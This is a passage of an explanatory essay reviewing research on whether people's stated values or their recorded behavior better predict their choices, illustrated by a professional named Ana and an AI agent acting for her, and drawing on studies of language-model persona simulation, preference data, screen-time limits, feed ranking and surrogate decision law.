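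The researchers gave a language model one source about a person at a time and asked it to answer 150 survey questions as that person would. They always hid the answers it had to predict. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of the table scores each source on a scale where 0 percent matches the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, and 100 percent matches how consistently the person answered the same questions two weeks apart.

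| Basis for the prediction | Answers correct | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 2% |
| Age, gender and similar facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

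The paragraph is the source most like the "About" page of a personal website, and it was almost worthless for predicting the person's answers and choices. The model apparently used stereotypes to fill in what the paragraph left out. Its answers leaned about 16 percentage points away from the person's own and toward those of a simulation that knew only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party.

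Length explains only part of the interview's advantage. When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words, accuracy fell only to 67.1 percent. The rest may come from who chooses the topics. People writing about themselves choose what to mention, while an interviewer asks about topics they might leave out, such as jobs, religion and arrests. A 1,300-word essay by Ana about returning to work would probably give a model less information about her than 1,300 words of her answers to an interviewer's questions.

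Bullet-point summaries of the interviews did almost as well as transcripts (68.7 percent), so the model mostly used the facts in the interviews and relied little on how people talked. The researchers found that interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

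Unprompted writing seems to be less useful. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to fill in a personality questionnaire as those people would. The posts didn't consistently improve the models' answers, and longer extracts didn't reliably help. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so a current one might infer more from the same posts.

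### Choices with money at stake

Park and colleagues' participants also played five games for real money. In one, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. In another, two players earn the most together if both cooperate, but each gains by betraying the other. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far off the predictions were on average.

Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, or $2.80 if the most a player could give away was $10. The model's error was 0.29 when it had the interview and the surveys, and 0.27 when it had only facts such as age and gender. These differences were not statistically significant. The two-hour interview about a person's life, which had been so useful for predicting survey answers, did not measurably improve predictions of what the person did with money.

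The retest allows a rough comparison with behavior. Participants' choices in the same games two weeks apart differed by only 0.21, so their earlier choices would have predicted the later ones better than the model did from any self-report. This comparison unfairly favors earlier choices, because the games were identical and people may have remembered what they did.

Park and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the model, which expected people to be more calculating in maximizing their own earnings than they were. They also suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how those values affect behavior when money or reputation is at stake. The model's predictions from surveys and interviews correlated less closely with individual choices (0.45 to 0.50) than its predictions from bare facts did (0.56). Expecting everyone to be somewhat too selfish would not explain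 this gap, because the model could still have told the more generous people from the less generous. The values people expressed may therefore have been a poor guide, though a different model might have used them better.

### What people ask for and what they reward

People often tell AI assistants what kind of answers they like. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests how well these statements match the answers people score highly. It uses PRISM, a public data set from 2023 in which participants first rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as being factual, creative or safe. In each of several conversations, up to four models then answered the same opening message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

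Length had the strongest association with the scores, although it wasn't on the list of qualities. Among answers to the same message, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher.

People's stated priorities predicted little about which features of the text they rewarded. Those who put factual answers first, for example, didn't give noticeably more credit to answers with many names and numbers. But counting names and numbers is a crude way to measure whether an answer is factual. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, they found that people gave somewhat higher scores to models with a reputation for the qualities they said they valued. Similarly, "Family comes first" might match Ana's friends' impression of her without helping her agent predict how many Saturdays she will spend at home.

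Specific requests were more informative. Participants could leave comments after each conversation, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave less credit for length in later conversations. By this reasoning, Ana's "I have to stop saying yes to Saturdays" should count for more in a forecast than "family comes first," although she has sent the first message every spring and kept traveling.

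None of this personal information helped much in predicting which answers people would prefer. A statistical model of what participants liked as a group put pairs of answers in the right order 65.8 percent of the time. Adding people's comments from other conversations helped most, but raised this by only 0.13 percentage points. Adding their stated priorities, or individual tastes estimated from their other ratings, made no detectable improvement. Using a better model of the group's preferences raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

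Two past choices were very useful in the lottery experiment, but past ratings were no help here. The median participant had only six conversations, and the answers differed in many ways at once. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's tastes separately from each half of their conversations, and the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of just 0.02. In their simulations, even real and stable differences in taste gave a correlation of at most about 0.04 with so little data. The reasons people gave for their choices were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves. Ellis and Huang could choose lotteries that would separate one person from another, while Ana's agent can use only the choices in her calendar.

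In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants about two years later and had each compare four versions of a model without knowing which was which.

| Version of the model | How often people liked its first answer best |
|---|---|
| Trained on that person's own earlier ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| No extra training | 22.0% |
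| Given a written profile of the person | 17.7% |

With random picking, each version would be chosen 25 percent of the time. Training on the individual's own ratings brought only a small gain over training on everyone's, and the gain just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The version using the written profile did worse than the one with no information, but mostly because its answers were shorter, so this result isn't good evidence that profiles mislead.

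Ninety-two percent of participants agreed that the statement they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences. So a statement can still seem accurate years later to the person who wrote it, yet be hard to turn into better answers.

Behavioral traces predicted people's rankings and ratings poorly in the same experiment. Kirk and colleagues logged which version people wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. The version people wrote to first or most was also the one they ranked or rated best only 30 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random guess among four. People may write at length to a version because they like it or because it keeps misunderstanding them.

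Chen and colleagues describe a study of fiction with a similar result to the PRISM ratings. Sixty readers stated their tastes, and then each chose one text from each of 100 pairs of creative texts. Their stated tastes were of limited use for modeling their choices.

### When behavior is the weaker measure

In the evidence so far, behavior has mostly predicted people's answers and choices at least as well as their words have. Psychologists who measure traits with laboratory tasks have often found that words predict better.

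In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of how willing they were to take risks. Twenty-two were self-reports, such as how likely someone would be to go white-water rafting. Nine came from tasks, most of them played for money. In one, people pump up a virtual balloon that is worth more the bigger it gets, until it bursts. The other eight were people's reports of how often they did risky things such as smoking or gambling.

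The self-reports and the tasks had an average correlation of only 0.06. The tasks also correlated weakly with one another (0.08), while the correlation among self-reports was somewhat higher (0.20). Self-reports were also more closely related to people's risky habits (0.13) than tasks were (0.03). When 109 participants repeated everything six months later, their two sets of self-reports correlated at 0.68 on average and their two sets of task results at 0.46. A later analysis of 358 measures, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, also found that task results were considerably less stable than self-reports.

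Dang, King and Inzlicht, in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, put part of the blame on low reliability, which they define as

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Suppose that people's true scores have a variance of 4 on both a questionnaire and the balloon task. The questionnaire's error variance is 1, so its reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. The task's error variance is 4, because results swing with luck and mood, so its reliability is 4/8, or 0.5. Error of this kind hides part of any real relationship:

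observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Two measures with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 would show a correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63, even if they measured exactly the same trait. If the true correlation were 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.32.

In Frey and colleagues' data, what people say about risk and what they do in the laboratory have an average correlation of 0.06. Correcting for the measures' average reliabilities, 0.68 and 0.46, raises this to about 0.11 (0.06/√(0.68 × 0.46)). Unreliability therefore explains only a little of the gap between the two. Frey and colleagues made the correction separately for each pair of measures, and the gap remained.

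A task can also be unreliable because people are too similar. In the Stroop task, people name the color of a word's ink, and almost everyone slows down by a similar amount when the word RED appears in green. The effect is therefore easy to demonstrate but nearly useless for telling people apart. If the variance between people is 1 and the error variance is 4, the reliability is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Ana's working hours have the same weakness if her colleagues all work about as long as she does.

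According to Dang and colleagues, the correlations are also weak because tasks and questionnaires measure different things. A task usually measures how well people do on an unusual problem when they try their best, while a questionnaire asks how they usually behave. For example, people with narcissistic or psychopathic traits do no worse than others on reliable tests of empathy but describe themselves as unempathetic. They seem able to empathize but not inclined to. An agent that wants to know how Ana treats her colleagues needs to know what she is inclined to do.

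Self-reports might agree with each other only because people flatter themselves in the same way each time. Frey and colleagues also measured risky habits by self-report, so someone who likes to seem daring could have exaggerated in both sets of answers. In reply, they cite a review of impulsivity research in which ratings by other people correlated at about 0.5 with self-reports and only about 0.1 with tasks. A study of students from low-income French schools, *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, also found that questionnaires predicted relevant outcomes better than a task did. Questionnaires filled in by teachers, which researchers had expected to do worst, had the highest correlations with students' behavior and school results.

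Someone who trusts behavior can fairly reply that they didn't mean behavior like an afternoon of pumping balloons. If the balloon task's errors vary independently from day to day, averaging four sessions would cut its error variance from 4 to 1 and raise its reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. Ana's calendar covers hundreds of working days, so it should be a far more reliable measure of how she spends her time than any single task. The laboratory results are a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from one or two of her choices.

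### Whether each source predicts what resembles it

Park and colleagues suggest that surveys may be good at predicting attitudes because this is "like predicting like." This might also explain why choices were the better predictor in the lottery experiment and self-reports were better in Frey and colleagues' study. The table compares sources that resemble what researchers were predicting with sources that don't.

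| What researchers predicted | Similar source | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choices (65% correct with no information) | Earlier lottery choices: 74% | Written instructions: 71% |
| Choices in money games (average error 0.28 when guessing the mean) | The same games two weeks earlier: 0.21 | Interview and surveys: 0.29 |
| Self-reported risky habits | Self-reported attitudes to risk: correlation of 0.13 | Laboratory tasks: 0.03 |
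| Which AI answers people prefer (65.8% correct from general tastes) | The person's other ratings: no detectable gain | Stated priorities: no detectable gain |

The first three rows fit the idea, but the last doesn't. Frey and colleagues' tasks don't fit it either. They resembled each other more than they resembled a questionnaire, yet people's results on one task were barely related to their results on another. Resemblance helps little when there is too little data or too much noise.

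Some of the apparent support may also come from measuring both attitudes and habits with the same method, a problem Campbell and Fiske described. People who rate everything highly will do so on surveys about either one, so their answers on one survey will seem to predict their answers on the other.

A source seems to predict a choice better when it records how the person handled a similar trade-off, and text can do this as well as behavior. Claude's written summaries of people's lottery choices predicted later choices about as well as the choices themselves. Written requests for shorter answers were informative about length because length was their subject. Ana's eight acceptances and one refusal are the closest match for the next Saturday request, but the closest match for the offer of a post abroad might be a letter explaining why she once turned down a job in Boston.

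### Memoirs, years of logs and large decisions

None of these experiments gave one model a person's memoir and another model years of the same person's logs, then asked both to predict an important decision. The written material ranged from short instructions to a two-hour interview that participants didn't have to publish under their names. The record of behavior was either a handful of conversations or 13 lottery choices, from which participants earned an average of $12. Even the month of chatbot conversations that Yun, Su and Wang collected is brief compared with a decade of email.

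It's hard to guess which source would predict better in a fuller test. Years of logs would average out much of the noise that weakened the short records. A memoir would contain more facts than a paragraph, but its author would have chosen them for an audience and remembered them imperfectly. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of everyday computer use to self-reports, which would at least show whether the two together predict better than either alone.

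A test of which source predicts better would have to stop collecting both sources on a fixed date and then wait, because a memoir written after a decision may report it. Researchers would do better to ask each agent for a probability and check whether the people it rated as likelier to change jobs, for example, did so more often. If 10 percent of people change jobs in a given year, an agent that predicts "stays" for everyone will be right 90 percent of the time and miss every change.

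The test would also need many participants, because people make few large decisions. Suppose two agents disagreed on a quarter of their predictions, as in the lottery experiment, and one was right 3 percentage points more often. With one decision per person, researchers would need about 2,200 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Each participant would have to hand over a memoir and years of private records, and people willing to do that are unlikely to be typical.

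## What it means when words and behavior conflict

Even if a larger test showed that Ana's calendar predicts her decisions better than her essay does, her agent still wouldn't know whether she wants its help carrying out those decisions. That depends on why her words and behavior differ.

### Five readings of a gap

People may fail to live up to a value because they never meant what they said. For example, a manager might praise work-life balance at recruitment fairs and mock it in the office. He shows his insincerity by making the claim only where it benefits him. Private regret and sacrifices that nobody will hear about are evidence against insincerity.

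Another possibility is weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgment of what is best, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. Regret is an obvious but weak sign of this, because it is easy to express and doesn't always mean the person thinks they chose wrongly. A surgeon may regret every family dinner she misses and still think she was right to operate. Seeking restraint despite the sacrifice is a better sign. A gambler who asks casinos to ban him gives up something he wants in order to protect something he wants more. An observer learns less from a gambler who doesn't ask, because the gambler may not expect to lapse again.

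People sometimes don't act on what they say they value because they lack the opportunity. A man who says he cares about singing might miss choir practice because he drives his father to dialysis. To find out whether he cares, an observer should see what he does once he no longer has to drive, and allow him a few months, since he may keep missing practice out of habit.

Words and behavior can also conflict because the person has changed his mind. If a man's blog posts in favor of vegetarianism end in March and he first orders a steak in May, the order of events shows that both sources were accurate at the time. Words and acts that contradict each other in the same month need a different explanation.

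Finally, the person may have described the value too broadly. A woman who says she never lies tells her host that the burnt fish was delicious. If someone points this out, she probably won't be embarrassed, because she never meant to include polite lies. This explanation fits if her exceptions follow a rule she would state in advance and let other people use. The rule is an excuse if she produces it only when caught and it covers only her own case.

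Ana's agent has some evidence for and against each reading.

| Reading | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | The partners voting on her promotion have read the essay | She says similar things to her husband and sister |
| Weakness of will | She complains about the trips every spring and keeps taking them | She has done nothing to make refusing easier |
| Lack of opportunity | Her firm expects 60-hour weeks | She refused one Saturday and kept her job |
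| Changed mind | The essay is a year old | Her messages before and since agree with it |
| Too broad a description | "Family" could mean the school fees | She wouldn't need to stop trips that served her family |

A change of mind fits the evidence worst, and complete insincerity fits it only slightly better. Weakness of will and lack of opportunity are harder to tell apart. Declining requests for Ana would help if she gives in to clients against her own judgment, but it could keep her from a promotion she wants if the partners really do punish refusals. The agent can find out what happened to colleagues who refused, and how Ana spent the Saturdays when no client asked for her. If she worked on most of those too, client requests aren't what keeps her from her family.

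Suppose her son had broken his arm the night before her one refusal. "Family comes first" might then mean that her family comes first in an emergency, and all nine decisions would fit that meaning. Her message to her sister still wouldn't fit, because if she were content with that rule, she would have nothing to stop.

### How closely values and intentions track behavior

A gap between words and behavior is weaker evidence of what a person values if most people have one. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) reports three studies of how people's values relate to common, recurrent behaviors. The researchers picked acts that should each mainly express one value, then compared how often people did them with how important those people considered the value. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behavior. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were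 moderately related to it, while security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were only marginally related. Ana's two conflicting values, benevolence and achievement, are both in the weakest group.

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms partly explain the weak correlation between some values and behavior. Later research used "take care of a friend or family member who was sick" as an example of benevolence. People who care little about benevolence do this too, because everyone expects it of them, so the act doesn't distinguish them from people who care about it more. Such a weak correlation doesn't mean that people's values are fake.

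*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) discusses another reason for weak correlations, which is that some acts express opposite values in different people. If half the consultants at Ana's firm travel on Saturdays out of ambition and half to provide for their children, Saturday travel may not correlate with either value, even though every trip expresses one of them.

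Skimina and colleagues also distinguish what matters to a person in general from what matters to her at a given moment. A value affects a particular act only if something in the situation brings it to mind. They asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important nine values were to them while doing it. Ana's calendar doesn't record how important her values were to her at the time. When a client phones at three in the afternoon, perhaps nothing in the conversation reminds her of her children, in which case she would be closer to forgetting a value than to betraying it.

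However, Lee, Bardi and colleagues propose in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that values relate more strongly to behavior in people who consider them more important. *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?* (2024) found this pattern in samples of 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults, even for behavior measured one or two years later. Ana says she puts family above everything else, so her agent should expect her behavior to show it more than the average correlation suggests.

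An intention is more specific than a value, and researchers can change it experimentally. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatment strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behavior by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person ranked above about 75 percent of the control group on intention but only about 64 percent on behavior.

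Breaking a habit seems even harder. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behavior across 465 studies. In the 239 studies that took past behavior into account, the figure was 0.22. So intentions predict behavior partly because people often intend to keep doing what they already do, whereas Ana intends to stop.

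Conner and Norman also report that finding an activity pleasant predicted later changes in behavior better than considering it beneficial, though both relationships were small (0.13 and 0.05). Ana's enjoyment of the trips, if she has any, may influence her behavior more than her opinion of them. People often fail to carry out sincere intentions, so her eight trips are weak evidence that she didn't mean her resolutions.

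### Phone use that people pay to restrict

Phone logs are among the largest records of what people do, and they include some behavior that people would pay to prevent. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers focused on web browsers and five services that participants found especially tempting: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat and YouTube.

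In one experiment, researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app on their phones. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, and in most cases participants couldn't immediately override a limit they had reached. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent set ones that restricted their use, and they were still using them in the last weeks of the experiment. The group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on tempting apps over 12 weeks, a reduction of 16 percent. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits.

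That is only 20 cents a day, but someone who always used her phone exactly as much as she wanted would pay nothing for it to cut her off.

Another randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps less than the control group did, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three. This suggests part of people's use is habit. When Allcott and colleagues included both self-control and habit in one economic model, they estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the use.

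This figure depends on the model's assumptions, such as how fast habits fade. The participants had volunteered for the experiment, which took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their ideal screen time. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the limits would have had a smaller effect. Even if 31 percent is right, more than two-thirds of the use would remain without self-control problems. An agent that dismissed all of Ana's screen time as compulsion would make a bigger mistake than one that treated it all as time she wanted to spend. Minutes she wants and minutes she doesn't look the same in the log, so the agent needs evidence like the limits to tell them apart.

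### A feed that people use more but barely prefer

Social media companies generally use people's behavior to decide what to show them. Twitter's ranking algorithm, for example, predicted which posts a user would reply to, share or linger over. In the company's randomized tests, people spent more time on the site with this feed than with one that showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. By the standard of revealed preference, users liked the algorithm's feed better.

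For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that each of 806 American users would have seen in Twitter's algorithmic feed and in the chronological feed in February 2023. They showed participants these tweets in random order and asked whether they wanted to see tweets like them. Participants rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than tweets from the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger.

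Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about 20. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed at about the same level. People's considered preferences were therefore no more broad-minded than their clicks.

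The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets in a row isn't much like scrolling. Some may also have turned down angry tweets because wanting them sounds bad. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which feed people really want, but it does show that a company can get people to spend more time on its site even if they think the site has hardly improved.

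### Two selves and one stream of clicks

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain mathematically how this can happen even if a company only wants to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

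In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Suppose Ana watches short videos at night. Her reflective self decides whether to open the app, and wants to continue after each video with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it. But each video has a probability *p* of hooking her impulsive self, which then starts the next one before her reflective self can intervene.

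While her reflective self is still interested, a video is worth *v* to it on average, and whatever else she could be doing is worth *W*. The expected number of videos she watches and her expected net benefit are

videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos she wants, and the second covers those she watches only because she is hooked. Let *v* be 1.5 and *W* (the value of sleep) be 1, and let *q* start at 0.8, so she wants five videos on average.

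| The feed | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hooks her (p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest longer (q = 5/6, p = 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More tempting (p = 1/2) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Still more tempting (p = 2/3) | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |

The two feeds that keep her for six videos look equally successful in the log, but one is worth twice as much to her as the other. The feed with the longest sessions in the table does her the least good. If the company raised *p* to 3/4, the benefit would be −0.5, so her reflective self wouldn't open the app. The company would see her use rise steadily and then drop to zero. A sudden stop after heavy use is another sign that some of the use was unwanted, although people also quit because they are bored or busy.

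In this model, a change can make videos both harder to resist and more worthwhile, so tempting content isn't always bad. You can't tell from session length alone whether videos became more tempting, more worthwhile, or both.

The conclusions also depend on which decisions each self controls. In a related 2025 model, *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, the reflective self decides whether to engage with each item and the impulsive self decides for how long. If that is closer to the truth, an agent should learn more from what Ana opens than from how long she stays. An agent cannot tell from either model which one describes her.

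### Whose ideals decide what counts as a lapse

Kleinberg and colleagues say that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's "actual" preferences. They assume this rather than infer it from the clicks, and someone else could use the same equations but treat the preferences of the self that enjoys the videos as the actual ones.

Critics of this approach think the assumption gives an observer too much power. Once an agent is allowed to call some of Ana's choices lapses, it can discard whatever it disapproves of and claim to be serving the real Ana. An agent that thinks mothers belong at home on Saturdays can call the trips lapses, while one that admires ambition can dismiss the message to her sister as a passing mood.

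People don't always judge more wisely when they are calm, either. Someone planning her week on Sunday evening may forget how much she enjoys her work, or hold herself to an ideal she picked up from her parents. The phone experiment gives this objection some support. People paid to cut their use reported better concentration, but showed no statistically significant changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. We might have expected more improvement if they had been losing hours to something they didn't want. On the other hand, participants who set limits chose them for themselves and kept them for weeks, so nobody was imposing an ideal on them from outside.

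George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found evidence of the bias that critics fear in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). They asked people when someone's behavior reflects his "true self," the person he is deep down. Participants were more likely to see the true self in behavior they considered morally good than in behavior they considered bad, and their answers varied with their own moral values. One case involved a Christian who believes that same-sex relationships are wrong but is attracted to men. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to see the attraction as part of his true self. The tendency to see the true self as good held whether the behavior came from a belief or a feeling, so participants weren't simply following a rule such as "trust the heart."

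Readers who side with Huckleberry Finn's behavior and Juliet's principles may be doing the same thing. A language model trained on human writing could easily have learned to do it too, although these studies tested only people.

This research is about how people judge others. It means that an agent's feeling that it has recognized the real Ana is poor evidence that it has, but it doesn't show that weakness of will is an illusion. Suppose a man gives money to everyone who asks him in the street, regrets it every evening and has started leaving his wallet at home. If regret and efforts to restrain oneself are the signs of weakness of will, his generosity is as much a weakness of will as a gambler's betting. Most people would hesitate to call it that, probably because they approve of generosity.

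An agent can check its interpretation for bias by imagining the values swapped. Suppose Ana's essay had said that her career comes first, but her calendar showed her leaving at three every day to collect her children, and she told her sister every spring, "I have to stop leaving early." An agent that would take those early departures as evidence of her true feelings, but treats the Saturday trips as lapses, is relying on its own opinion of how mothers should live.

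The agent should also call something a lapse only on evidence from Ana, such as her disowning the motive or giving something up to resist it. When it can reach her, it could offer something like the phone limits, a rule that automatically declines Saturday requests and takes a day to switch off. If she turns the rule on and keeps it after losing a client because of it, the agent has much better evidence than a yearly complaint. If she says no, she may be happy with her Saturdays, or she may wrongly expect to refuse the next request without help. The control group in the phone experiment kept underestimating their future use by about 4 percent, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

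The wording of the offer also matters. "Would you like me to protect your time with your family?" implies that the trips are a problem, whereas "Should I accept or decline Saturday requests?" lets Ana decide whether they are.

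## How to use the evidence when deciding for someone else

A neutrally worded question helps only if Ana can answer it. Doctors and judges often have to decide for people who will never again be able to answer, so they have had to settle what counts as evidence of what those people would have wanted.

### What courts and statutes accept

Claire Conroy was an elderly nursing-home resident with severe, permanent mental and physical impairments who was fed through a tube in her nose. In 1985, New Jersey's highest court used her case, *Matter of Conroy* (often cited as *In re Conroy*), to set out when others may stop life-sustaining treatment for such patients. Its main test, a strict form of substituted judgment, allows treatment to stop if it is clear that this particular patient would have refused it, regardless of what a reasonable or average person would have chosen.

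The court will consider almost anything that bears on the patient's intent. This includes a living will, what she told a relative or a doctor she wanted, her appointment of someone to decide for her, her reactions to other people's treatment, her religious beliefs, and a "consistent pattern of conduct" in earlier decisions about her own care. In *Conroy*, the court said it had erred in the earlier case of Karen Quinlan by disregarding what she had told friends about artificially prolonging the lives of dying people.

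Neither words nor conduct automatically carries more weight. The weight depends on how recent, consistent, thoughtful and specific the evidence is, and on how mature the person was at the time. A healthy young person's offhand remark about not wanting to live in some condition would not be clear proof of their wishes twenty years later. A carefully considered position might be, especially if the person wrote it down, held it for years or acted on it in similar circumstances.

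Ana's evidence looks like this by the same standards:

| Evidence | Recent | Consistent | Thought through | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | A year old | Agrees with her messages | Probably, but for readers | No |
| Message to her sister | Last week | Much the same every spring | Perhaps not | Yes, about Saturdays |
| Saturday trips | Yes | Eight of nine | The calendar doesn't show it | Yes |

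The message is better evidence than the essay in every respect except care, and the trips are good evidence in every respect the calendar can show. Neither the message nor the trips would be clear proof against the other, but the court required clear proof for decisions that end a life.

It also requires the decision-maker to know as much about the treatment as a competent patient would need to before choosing. In Ana's case, that would include knowing whether the partners really punish people who refuse to work on a Saturday.

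Many patients never made their wishes about treatment clear. The court thought it "naive" to pretend that a guess about such a patient respects her right to decide for herself, so it added two tests based on her best interests. Under the first, treatment may stop if some trustworthy evidence suggests she would have refused it and her suffering markedly outweighs what she still enjoys. Under the second, treatment may stop without any evidence of her wishes, but only if her pain is so severe that continuing would be inhumane. Even then, doctors must continue if she once asked to be kept alive in spite of any pain. If the evidence is unclear, the court prefers to err in favor of preserving life.

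In England and Wales, the starting point is instead the person's best interests. Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the decision-maker to consider her past and present wishes and feelings, particularly any relevant written statements she made while she had capacity. The decision-maker must also consider the beliefs and values likely to influence her decision and other factors she would probably consider. The section doesn't list past conduct, although conduct can be evidence of someone's wishes. It also forbids deciding merely on the basis of behavior that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions.

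The section also requires the decision-maker to consider whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity, and to help her take part in the decision as far as practicable. Ana will probably switch her phone on tomorrow morning, so her agent should first find out whether the client can wait.

### What an ordinary agent may do

Ana hasn't lost capacity, so the closer comparison is with the law on employees, brokers and others who act for people who are busy elsewhere. US courts often consult the American Law Institute's summary of that law, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under it, an agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants it done.

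A principal can convey without words that an agent may act for them. A Texas court, in *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate*, quoted the Restatement's view that even silence can count as consent if a reasonable person who disagreed would have spoken up. Suppose Ana's agent had already accepted two Saturdays for her, and she had seen this and said nothing. The agent would have some reason to think she was content for it to accept a third. The trips she accepted herself are weaker evidence, since someone can agree to something eight times and still not want anyone else to agree to it for her.

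Authority also extends to whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's aims, as the agent reasonably understands them. In an example from Open Casebook, a publisher of law teaching materials, someone who asks you to repair their car's brakes doesn't have to authorize each turn of the wrench, but hasn't authorized you to open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. The limits can be hard to draw. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute over whether homeowners had to accept terms printed on packages of shingles because their roofers had opened the packages.

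Ana did not address the essay or the message to her agent, so neither authorizes the agent to decline anything. Both can still help the agent understand what she is trying to achieve.

### How often relatives guess right

Advance directives, documents in which people say what treatment they would want, would make much of this guesswork unnecessary. But Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) point out in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that many people never complete one. The decision then usually falls to a relative or someone else the patient chose, known as a surrogate.

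In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and his colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical situations and surrogates tried to predict their answers. According to Pallimed's *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006), the surrogates predicted correctly 68 percent of the time, and those whom the patients had chosen did no better.

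If each question had two possible answers and surrogates tossed a coin whenever they didn't know, 68 percent accuracy would mean that they knew roughly 36 percent of the answers. The true figure may be lower, since a surrogate can often be right just by giving the most common answer. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that software using only facts such as age and sex could match surrogates' accuracy.

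Starke and colleagues tested a machine-learning predictor on Swiss data. It was right up to 70.6 percent of the time, which its developers describe as comparable to or better than typical estimates for surrogates. The difference between the software and surrogates is under three points and comes from studies with different people and questions, so it isn't good evidence that the software is better. But fatigue and fear don't affect its predictions, and it can make one for a patient who has no relatives.

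### A language model of one patient

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed inferring a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. Critics objected that even an accurate guess doesn't respect the patient as an individual, because it ignores her own values and reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), by Brian Earp and colleagues, responds to this objection by proposing to further train a language model on material from the patient's own life, such as her emails, blog posts, purchases and browsing history. Doctors and relatives could then use the model to predict what she would want.

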